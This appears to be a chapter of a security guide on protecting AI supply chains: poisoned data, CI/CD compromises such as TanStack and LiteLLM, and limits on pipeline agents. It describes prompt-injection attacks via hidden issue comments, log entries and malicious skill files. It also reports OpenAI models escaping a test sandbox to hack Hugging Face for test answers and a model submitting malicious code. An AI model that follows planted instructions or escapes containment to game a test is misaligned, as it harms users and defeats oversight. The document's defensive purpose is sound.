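Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because for an attack to work, the agent has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger is.

### Official guidance on AI data

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the joint guidance on 22 May. Besides the measures for snapshots, the guidance recommends encryption, access controls, secure deletion, regular risk assessments and quantum-resistant signatures. It also adopts the 2023 proposal to publish hashes for web datasets and recommends that publishers periodically recheck the datasets' addresses.

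Companies that use other people's data or models should ask the provider to certify that they contain no known compromised data. However, a provider can honestly certify this even if there is poisoned data that nobody has detected.

Text collected directly from the web has no reviewed original to compare it with. The guidance suggests trusting such text only if it appears on many different sites, but an attacker could meet that test by posting comments automatically. The guidance also advises organisations that can't vet this data not to use it for now.

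Some of the advice looks weaker after the later experiments. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data made little difference. The guidance also treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a backdoor may cause no such change. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

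The March 2026 guidance from New Zealand's NCSC and its partners is newer, but covers the whole AI supply chain.

### Datasets that carry code

In July 2026, code in a dataset let an attacker into Hugging Face, causing damage before any training began. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but did not identify the model that ran it.

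Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

The two companies' first accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI later published a technical report that includes both. Forlini (2026) covered its release on 26 August in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's report, the models also reached limited internal data and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

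Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face also found that the attack had affected no other public models, datasets, packages or Spaces (apps hosted on the site). The models also read some technical records of search queries.

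A company with manifests from before 9 July, when the intrusion began, could also check its own models and datasets against them.

Hugging Face's later account describes a malicious data file that contained pointers to files on the processing machine. The machine then returned the contents of those files, including passwords. Refusing datasets with loading scripts is therefore not enough. Companies should also prefer simple formats such as JSON Lines, which hold only text, numbers and other plain values, and keep the programs that read them up to date.

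If a dataset comes in a more complex format, the company should first open it in the kind of sandbox it uses for new models. It can convert the data to a simple format there, make the manifest from the converted copy, and give the training job only that copy.

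## Securing the build and training pipeline

Once the company has approved its packages, base model and support records, its CI/CD pipeline turns them into a product. The pipeline automatically tests, builds and releases software each time the source changes. An attacker who controls it can publish a malicious release under the company's name without changing any approved file. Attackers did this to two fairly well-defended projects in 2026, the TanStack web libraries in May and LiteLLM in October.

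### What a pipeline job receives

Suppose the company keeps the gateway's source on GitHub and runs its pipeline with GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the repository lists the jobs to run and the events that start them, such as a new commit or a pull request (a proposed change). GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine that it deletes afterwards.

The job downloads the source code at a particular commit and any ready-made actions the workflow uses. Anyone who can change either can run code in the job. The workflow file needs the most protection, because someone who edits it can replace the whole build.

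Many jobs save time by restoring a cache, typically a folder of packages that an earlier job downloaded. Jobs tend to use cached files without checking where they came from, so an attacker who can write to the cache can often run code in the job.

Some jobs also need secrets, such as the password for a cloud account. A malicious program in such a job may be able to read the password and send it elsewhere. If the password is permanent, it keeps working after the job ends.

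An identity token avoids that last problem. It is a short-lived credential that names the repository, workflow and branch a job belongs to. GitHub signs it, so other services can accept it instead of a password. A job can request one if the workflow file gives it the `id-token: write` permission. This permission applies to the whole job, so every step, and every package a step runs, can request a token.

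### Trusted publishing

PyPI and npm use identity tokens for trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow may release a package. At each release, the job sends its identity token, and the registry checks GitHub's signature and the repository and workflow names in the token. PyPI then issues an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes.

With trusted publishing, a project no longer has to store a permanent publishing token like the one LiteLLM's attackers used in March 2026. If LiteLLM had used it, the attackers would have had to run code inside the right workflow at the right time.

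That is harder but still possible. The registry can determine which workflow a request came from, but not whether the workflow's own code or an intruder's code sent it.

### The TanStack compromise of May 2026

TanStack had already adopted trusted publishing to eliminate permanent tokens, and every maintainer used two-factor authentication, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers combined three weaknesses without taking over any maintainer's account. SLSA, the project behind a framework for grading build security, describes the weaknesses in order.

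The attack on TanStack began with an unsafe workflow trigger. GitHub has two triggers that can start a workflow when an outsider opens a pull request. The `pull_request` trigger runs the outsider's code with read-only access and without the repository's secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger runs the workflow with the main repository's privileges, which is useful for chores such as labelling but safe only if the workflow never runs the outsider's code. TanStack's `bundle-size.yml` workflow used `pull_request_target` and ran that code. The attackers forked the repository, named the fork `configuration` to make it hard to find, and opened a pull request from it.

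Their code then poisoned the cache by storing malicious files under the name that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub normally keeps caches from outside pull requests separate from the main branch's, but the first workflow ran in the main repository's context, so, as Appwrite explains, it saved its cache there too. Limiting that workflow's permissions would not have prevented this, because GitHub's permission settings did not cover writing to the cache.

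The next time the release workflow ran, it restored the poisoned cache and so executed the attackers' code. The workflow had permission to request an identity token. The malicious code took the token from the runner's memory and published to npm directly, without waiting for the workflow's own publishing step.

*CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, puts the releases between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. In that time the attackers published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong in the main branch or the release workflow, because the attackers had changed neither.

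An outside researcher noticed the releases within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers deprecated them within the hour, but npm still installs deprecated versions and only shows a warning. npm removed the files later that evening.

The malware was a worm, so it spread by itself from one project to others. LiteLLM reports that the wider attack produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the AI company Mistral's Python library for using its models. The malware ran as soon as a program imported the library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using that library. OpenAI was also among the victims of the TanStack attack.

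### SLSA's levels and the argument over TanStack

All 84 malicious versions came with valid, signed provenance. The provenance correctly listed GitHub's own runners, the `TanStack/router` repository and the `release.yml` workflow on the main branch, so a user who checked it had no reason to reject the packages.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how well a project protects such records and the process behind them. Version 1.2 has two separate scales. The build track covers the step from source code to finished package, and the source track covers how changes get into the source.

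| Level | What it requires | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the maker built the package | The maker, who could have written anything in it |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform that runs the build and signs the record | Every developer who can influence the pipeline |
| Build 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The platform, and whoever controls any shared workflow it relies on |
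| Source 1 | Source code in a version control system such as Git | Everyone who can change the repository |
| Source 2 | A preserved history, with a signed record for each new revision | The same people, although they can't quietly rewrite the past |
| Source 3 | Constant enforcement of the project's stated rules on its important branches | Whoever sets the rules |
| Source 4 | Agreement between two trusted people on every change to those branches | Those two people, and the security of their accounts |

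According to SLSA's maintainers, the malicious TanStack packages had validly signed attestations, but at most at Build Level 2, because npm's built-in provenance goes no higher. Several reports had described the attestations as Level 3, which would mean that the strictest build level had failed. Level 3 forbids three things that happened in this attack: one build adding false entries to a cache that another uses, a build accessing the platform's signing secrets, and one build affecting the environment of a later one. A platform that met Level 3 would therefore have blocked the cache step.

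The maintainers are right about what the standard requires, but that hardly helps someone who installed the packages, because a provenance record names the builder without stating which level it meets. Users have to find that out themselves. Level 2 provenance still protects against lookalike packages and against the mix-up between public and internal packages that Birsan demonstrated, because an attacker who publishes an impostor package can't produce a record that points to the real project's repository.

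To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow, who may be more careful than dozens of separate developers. But a shared workflow that restores the project's ordinary cache could still let in poisoned files, so a team adopting one should check how it handles caches.

SLSA's maintainers also list problems that no build level solves. SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe, and TanStack's unsafe trigger could have exposed other secrets even if the cache had been clean. A build level also does not show that the source code is harmless or the dependencies are sound. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, the provenance record can accurately describe how a malicious package was built, so checking the record more strictly does not help.

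An independent rebuild can reveal tampering during the build. Another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached those machines, so the two files would have differed. The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same bytes, which many projects haven't achieved. Users of those projects can still install the rebuilder's copy, but then they have to trust the rebuilder.

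Both workflow runs that published malicious versions ended in failure, because TanStack's tests detected a problem after the attacker had used the stolen token to publish. The maintainers estimate that an alert on releases from failed runs could have cut the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since the outside researcher needed at most 26 minutes to raise the alarm and much of the remaining delay came from removing the files. But the alert takes little effort to set up, and a project can't count on outsiders to watch its releases.

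### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM announced that it had rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack and published the first version from it on 30 March. Dholakia and Jaff describe a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, with short-lived credentials for releases. The project pinned its GitHub Actions and deleted about 6,000 open branches. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, by October the project released through a private repository and trusted publishing, signed its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to publish.

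*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. The key gave the attacker access to a separate system, the company's experimental platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed the mistake and flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key (The Vanguard USA, *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*).

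The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. The token belonged to one of the organisation's owners and gave full access to every LiteLLM repository, when it should have been limited to that task. The attacker added workflows that sent out stored secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two more engineers.

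On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, which stops people from changing important branches without review, and replaced the release workflow. The new workflow took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker then approved the release with a second engineer's account and deleted the workflow records with a third. LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

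PyPI blocked the release after about an hour and 40 minutes. By then people had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Container images under labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` remained malicious for two and a half hours. About four and a half hours after the malware sent out its first stolen passwords, the attacker was testing them to see which AI models the victims' Amazon accounts could use, so victims who waited until the next day to replace their passwords were probably too late.

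Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported LiteLLM's first theory, that the AI coding tool Claude Code had put the engineers' tokens into log files. Two days later, LiteLLM withdrew parts of its early account and said Wang's analysis was correct.

The approval rule failed because LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop requirement earlier that week, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the reason for the change, a "temporary push for more frequent releases". The new rule still required two accounts, but one attacker controlled both.

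An approval made with a stolen token shows only that someone had the token. To show that a second person took part, the approval has to require something that person physically holds, such as a security key they must touch. Even the original laptop rule might not have stopped this attacker, because the owner of a GitHub organisation can usually change its approval rules. The accounts people use every day must therefore not be able to change those rules.

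Unlike TanStack's packages, this release left a clue in its build records. The record for the container image named the lookalike repository, so an automatic comparison with the expected name would have rejected the image. A policy based on SLSA's source track that required evidence of branch protection and review for each commit would also have rejected the replaced workflow, as long as the attacker couldn't change the policy as well.

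### A procedure for releases

The steps below use GitHub's terms, but other pipeline systems have similar settings.

1. Run outside contributions with the `pull_request` trigger. Avoid `pull_request_target`, which TanStack removed after the attack. A team that needs it for labelling should make sure that the workflow never downloads or runs the contributor's code.

2. Pin every action by its full commit hash. Some actions download other tools or call further actions by a version label, so someone has to check those too. TanStack and LiteLLM both use zizmor, a free scanner that finds unpinned actions and other mistakes in workflow files.

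3. Give each workflow no permissions by default, then add what each job needs. A test job usually needs only to read the source. Only the publishing job should have `id-token: write`.

4. Separate testing, building and publishing into different jobs. The publishing job should receive the finished package and its hash, upload it, and do nothing else. It should not install dependencies or run the project's scripts, since either could give an attacker access to the identity token.

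5. Build releases without a shared cache. Separate jobs would have kept TanStack's identity token away from the poisoned files, but those files could still have altered the package during the build, and the publishing job would then have uploaded it. A fresh download from the lock file adds perhaps a few minutes to each release.

6. Set up trusted publishing and delete the old permanent tokens. If one remains active, an attacker can still use it to bypass the pipeline. The registry can also require that the job run in a particular GitHub environment, a named setting with its own approval rules.

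7. Require approval from a second person who uses a physical security key. Show that person the commit, the changes to the lock file and the workflow, and the hash of the package. Keep owner accounts for rare administrative work, and never give an owner's token to a program.

8. Send alerts to people who can stop a release. Useful triggers include a release from a failed run, a release without a matching run, a change to branch protection and the deletion of workflow records. Copy the logs to a separate system as they appear, so that an intruder who deletes them on GitHub doesn't destroy the evidence.

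9. Revoke an exposed key before cleaning up the file that contained it. Then try the old key to confirm that it no longer works, and have a second person close the task.

The next table applies the main measures to the three attacks. The March column includes the earlier break-in at Aqua Security.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning tools and actions | Would probably have helped | No effect | No effect |
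| Trusted publishing, with no permanent tokens | Would have blocked the direct upload | In use, but not enough | In use, but not enough |
| No shared cache for releases | No effect | Would have blocked it | No effect |
| Approval from a second account | No effect, since the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Doubtful, since the source looked normal | In use, but not enough |
| Approval with a physical key | No effect, for the same reason | Doubtful, for the same reason | Would have blocked it, if the owner's token couldn't remove the rule |
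| Checking the recorded source repository | Would have helped if LiteLLM had published such records | No effect, since the record was correct | Would have exposed the container image |
| Revoking every exposed credential | Would have stopped it at Aqua | No effect | Would have blocked it |

No measure in the table would have stopped all three attacks. A small team with little time could start with the permanent tokens and the release cache, because both changes take at most a few hours and don't slow daily work. Physical approval is more demanding because somebody has to be available for each release. LiteLLM dropped it for that reason, so a team that releases daily should give security keys to several approvers before it needs them.

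### Training jobs

Fine-tuning needs the same protections, but a training job may run for days on a shared machine and start from code that nobody has reviewed.

GitHub stops a job on its own runners after six hours. The example company's fine-tuning might fit within that limit on a single modern GPU, but larger projects run training on a separate cluster. GitHub's records then show that a job requested the training but not what the cluster did, so the cluster needs its own access rules and logs.

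Identity tokens also expire within minutes, long before a run that lasts for days is finished. The cluster can give each job its own identity and renew its short-lived credentials while it runs, which is safer than the permanent cloud password that teams are tempted to use. In the example, that identity needs to read the base model and the signed snapshot of support records, and to add files to one output folder. It should not be able to publish or sign anything, and a separate short job can do both after training ends.

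Shared GPU clusters make SLSA's isolation rules hard to meet. One team's job may start on a machine that another team has just used, and both teams may share a disk that stores downloaded packages, models and GPU code that PyTorch compiled in earlier runs. An attacker could poison any of these much as TanStack's cache was poisoned. A job that trains a model for release should therefore start from a fresh container, pinned by its digest, with its own empty caches. Downloading and compiling everything again adds only minutes to a run of many hours.

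The machines in a cluster exchange data throughout training. PyTorch's tools for this don't check who is connecting, and Ray, a popular program for distributing work across machines, is also designed to run on a trusted network. The cluster should be on a private network that office laptops and unrelated servers can't reach.

#### Checkpoints

Long training runs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can resume after a crash. A checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to adjust each weight. With common settings, a full checkpoint of the example model has 16 GB of weights, a 32 GB copy of those weights at higher precision and 64 GB of optimizer state, about 112 GB in all.

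Anyone who can edit a checkpoint can change the final model, and the training log may show only an ordinary restart. Many programs also save the optimizer state as a pickle, so an altered checkpoint can run code when the job resumes.

The training job should therefore write a manifest for each checkpoint and store the two files where jobs can add files but not replace them. When training resumes, the new job checks the manifest first, then loads any pickles with `weights_only=True`. One fast processor core can hash 112 GB in about a minute if the disk can read that fast, and the GPUs can continue training during the hashing.

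#### Notebooks

Researchers often develop training code in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results and let the user run the pieces in any order. The saved document may not match what ran, because the user can run a piece of code, change it and then save. Notebook servers also tend to run for weeks with access to a researcher's own passwords, which any package installed there can also read.

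Notebooks are fine for experiments, but the company shouldn't release a model trained in one. Once an experiment works, the researcher should move the code into an ordinary script, have a colleague review it, and retrain the model in the pipeline from the reviewed commit. The company can enforce this by letting only the pipeline add models to the folder of release candidates.

#### Evaluation gates

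Before a new model reaches customers, the pipeline should promote it, which means copying it to the store from which production servers load their models. An evaluation gate blocks promotion until the model passes a fixed set of tests:

1. A separate job loads the candidate in read-only form, checks it against its manifest and runs the tests. For the example company, the candidate is the finished GGUF file.
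2. The job records the scores together with the manifest's hash. The promotion job refuses any model with a different hash, so nobody can test one model and release another.
3. A second person compares the scores with those of the current model and approves the promotion, under the same rules as for a software release.

The test questions and pass marks should be in a repository that the training team can't change alone. The training job shouldn't have access to the questions, because a model that has trained on them will get a misleadingly high score.

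Pass marks have to allow for chance. Suppose the current model handles 90% of support conversations correctly, and the gate tests each new model on 500 of them. An equally good model will usually score between about 87% and 93%. A pass mark of 90% would reject it nearly half the time, and staff would soon learn to override the gate. A pass mark of 87% would rarely reject it, but could let through a model that is really two points worse. Using more test conversations reduces both errors. Some tests should allow no failures, such as those that check whether the model reveals one customer's details to another.

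A gate is good at catching failed training runs and clumsy tampering, but it can miss a backdoor. Teams are also most likely to skip the gate when a fix is urgent. The company can prepare a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes and keep the same approval rule.

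## Limiting what AI agents in the pipeline can do

Many teams now use AI agents for parts of the pipeline's work. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out with tools, such as a command line or access to GitHub. Coding agents write changes and open pull requests. Review bots comment on proposed changes, and triage bots label new issues (bug reports and requests) and look for duplicates. AIOps agents read the logs of running systems and may repair faults themselves. These agents usually hold credentials, and most read text that strangers can write.

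### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who opens an issue can therefore include instructions for the triage bot, such as to post its access token in a comment, and the bot may comply. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no rights in the project, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in most public repositories.

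Maintainers may never see instructions hidden in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source text. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but most agents receive the raw text with the comments included. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text meant for AI agents and found 2,281 examples. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items.

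The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The most common aim was to steal secrets. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with a hidden comment written as a maintenance notice. The comment was meant to make the project's agent for finding duplicate reports copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Eight other attacks were meant to forge an agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that an issue had already passed review. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online, because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

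The true number of attacks must be higher, since the search of issues and pull requests covered only HTML comments. It would have missed an instruction in an issue's title, for example.

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. Four models never carried out the attacker's instruction. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight cases (19%), including half of the attempts to forge a verdict. This result matters most for triage, because small models are a natural choice for a bot that runs on every new issue. The other four results are encouraging, but each model faced each attack only once. Even with no failures in 43 tries, a model's true failure rate on such attacks could be as high as 7%.

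### Attacks through agents in GitHub workflows

In December 2025 the security company Aikido warned that many projects had connected agents to their pipelines unsafely. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that put the text of an issue straight into the prompt of an agent that could run commands and held powerful tokens. Aikido found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. It tested the attack in a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository, where a planted issue made the agent publish test credentials. Google fixed the real workflow within four days. Aikido sells a scanner for such mistakes, but Google's fix supports Aikido's account.

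Some of the danger came from settings that developers had changed. Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code normally runs only for people with write access to the repository. The `allowed_non_write_users` setting can open it to everyone, and Daelman found that an attacker could then almost always obtain a privileged token.

Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, reported Aikido's warning on 4 December. Seventeen days later Cline, which makes a coding agent, added a triage workflow with that setting. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's account of what followed. The agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could take control of the job through an issue's title. The job had permission only to read the source code and write to issues, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, a weakness that attackers later used against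 TanStack. By poisoning the cache, a stranger could reach the release job's publishing tokens. Khan, in *Clinejection*, adds that these "nightly" tokens could also publish ordinary releases.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no fix until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours. Users were lucky that the extra program was harmless. A one-day cooldown on installing new releases would have blocked this one, and turning off install scripts would have stopped it from installing OpenClaw.

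An agent that can't run commands can still leak data. In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that planted text in a public issue could make agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows copy private code into a public comment. The agents could read every repository in the organisation, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026), which reports no known use of the method by attackers.

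### Malware that uses a developer's own agent

Attackers can also reach an agent by tampering with software on a developer's machine. In July 2025, an attacker altered the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token with excessive permissions, which let the attacker add code that went out automatically in version 1.84.0. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code started the Amazon Q agent with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

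A syntax error kept the code from running, and AWS found no damage to customers. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), although that figure covers all versions since its launch.

The next month's attack succeeded. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* traces the release to a flaw in a GitHub workflow that exposed an npm token. The malware's install script looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it used the agent to search the machine for valuable files (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). It then posted the stolen data in public GitHub repositories.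 Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* puts the loss at thousands of developer credentials. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to Strumpflohner and just over five according to Kurmi (2025).

Attackers who use an already installed agent don't have to write their own search program, and the agent's activity may look like normal work. Attackers have also put malware into copies of agents. On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* estimates that these versions may have affected up to 5,000 users.

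### False log entries that mislead AIOps agents

Even an AIOps agent that never reads GitHub issues can encounter strangers' text in logs. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, many programs write that name into the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives other examples, including request parameters and the text a browser sends to identify itself. The example company's gateway could also log parts of customers' messages.

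Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025), tested whether an attacker could mislead agents through log entries, using only an application's public pages. They set up a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, and had AI agents handle faults in them. Their attack program sent enough faulty requests to set off an alert. The requests also left log entries with a false explanation of the fault and a harmful remedy.

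The researchers tried three remedies: adding an attacker's package source, returning to a software version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They tested each with three applications, two agent designs and two models, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agents chose the attacker's remedy 90% of the time.

| Part of the experiment | Rate at which the agent chose the attacker's remedy |
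|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking service | 82% |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel service was harder to attack because outsiders could plant text only in its records of web addresses, and those records garbled the text. The more capable model also did somewhat better, so current models may resist more of these attacks.

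However, resistance to ordinary prompt injection is weak evidence that a model will resist false explanations. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injections, which simply order the agent to do something. None succeeded, and the agent often recognised them as malicious. A false explanation offers a plausible fix for the problem the agent is trying to solve, without a suspicious order. Three existing tools for detecting prompt injection consistently missed the false explanations.

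The 90% is a rate of bad proposals, so a person who checked each proposal could have stopped some of them. But the agents sometimes added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, which made the false diagnosis more convincing. Fixed rules are more dependable than human review here. If servers can install packages only from the company's private mirror, an agent can't add an attacker's source, even if someone approves the change.

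Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it:

1. Before deployment, the tool sends a unique marker word through every public input of the application.
2. It searches the logs and other records for that word, which shows which fields outsiders can fill in.
3. It makes a template for each affected kind of entry.
4. When the agent later asks for logs, the tool replaces the text in those fields with a neutral label, such as `User#12`. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 40 errors.

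With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks worked, and the agents solved ordinary faults about as well as before. People can still read the original logs. The defence depends on logs with a regular structure and on finding every public input, so a company should repeat the search whenever it changes the application. It also doesn't help if an attacker controls one of the agent's tools.

### Add-ons as dependencies

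Developers extend agents with add-ons. A rules file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, contains standing instructions for work in a folder. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one type of task. A tool server lets the agent use another system, such as a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A plug-in can bundle several of these.

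All of them can change what an agent does with its user's permissions, so they need the same care as software packages, but they often get less. Red Hat (2026) warns that plug-ins for Claude Code run without a sandbox, and that reinstalling one fetches the newest version, with no fixed version or hash to check it against. A skill may also call a script that contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to install the plug-in.

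Plain text is enough to attack an AI agent. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Vaughan (2026) reports a test of 2,826 malicious skill files. About 96% of the attacks worked on Gemini CLI, and 72–74% worked on another agent, Qwen Code.

Rules files are just as risky. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a malicious `AGENTS.md` that the security company Forever found on a customer's computer. Websites can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking. When researchers opened OpenAI's Codex there, it followed the file's instructions and installed malware in more than 90% of tests. They needed a different file for Claude Code, which sent the user's login token to an attacker's server in about half of tests.

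Pinning an add-on works only if the agent checks that it received the pinned version. In 2026 the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit of a plug-in but never confirmed that they had it, so an attacker who controlled the plug-in's repository could substitute other code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) lists fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. As of 18 September, Copilot had no fix, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it. AIR had separately found that people other than the original maintainers had taken over 925 skills, which had reached 134,000 agents.

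The safest course is to copy each approved add-on into the company's own repository, make a manifest of its files, and check the files against it before the agent starts. Automatic updates should be off. Changes to rules files need the same review as changes to workflow files, and developers shouldn't start agents in folders that hold downloads.

### A procedure for limiting agents

The procedure assumes that the model will fail to catch some text planted by attackers. It also limits the damage if a model misbehaves with no attacker involved, as happened in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, when a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

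1. List every agent, the text it reads, its credentials, and the places where it can write. An agent that reads strangers' text, has access to secrets and can publish anything needs changing first.

2. Give agents that read untrusted text read-only access and no shell. A triage bot can choose a label from a fixed list, and an ordinary script can check the choice and apply it. The bot should see only the repository it serves, since Noma's attack worked by moving private text into a public place. Its verdict should never be enough to let a change through.

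3. Remove HTML comments from issues and pull requests before an agent reads them. In the tests by Nakibly and Babo, no model followed an attack after this step. It won't remove visible instructions, such as one in a title.

4. Keep release credentials, and any cache that a release job uses, away from every agent. Test an agent's revoked tokens like any others, since Cline had relied on a management page that showed no active tokens.

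5. Require a person's approval for merges and deployments, and fix the text that the person approves. Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, showed that an attacker could wait until a maintainer assigned an issue to GitHub's coding agent, then quickly replace the text. The agent should receive a saved copy of what the maintainer saw. For a repair to a running system, the approver should look at the original logs as well as the agent's summary.

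6. Give each agent its own account, with short-lived credentials and a log on a separate system. A shared account makes it hard to tell which agent acted, and revoking its access stops all of them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content, because complete logs of long runs become expensive. The log of a repair should at least record which entries the agent read, what it proposed, who approved it and what changed.

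7. Test each agent with planted instructions before deployment, and again after any change to its model, prompt, tools or add-ons. Run the same task with and without the planted text, using imitation tools and fake secrets, and compare the actions. Include visible orders, hidden ones and false explanations in logs. A few dozen runs are too few to detect a rare failure. If 300 runs produce none, the true rate for those attacks is probably below 1%.

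Separate identities also help against stolen tokens. In a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, attackers ran malware in more than 1,800 GitHub repositories and stole cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The malware also forged passing test results to get around branch protection, then deleted the records of its run. GitHub can be set to accept a test result from only one named app, which makes forgery harder for someone with a developer's or an agent's stolen token.

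The hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents have a similar weakness. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write an identical note, so a program that acts on one has to check who wrote it.

For the example company, the limits could look like this:

| Agent | What it can do alone | What needs a person |
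|---|---|---|
| Triage bot | Choose a label from a fixed list | Any other change |
| Review bot | Comment on a proposed change | Approving or merging it |
| Coding agent | Write to its own branch and run tests in a sandbox | Merging, and adding a dependency |
| AIOps agent | Restart the gateway or start another copy of it | Installing software, changing settings or loading a different model |

### What the limits cost

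The case for letting agents act freely is strongest where people can't keep up. Nakibly and Babo counted 18.9 million new public issues and pull requests on GitHub in June 2026 and 29.4 million in September. A system that breaks at night also stays broken until someone is available to fix it. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, see the appeal of agents that repair faults without human help, especially to overworked operations teams.

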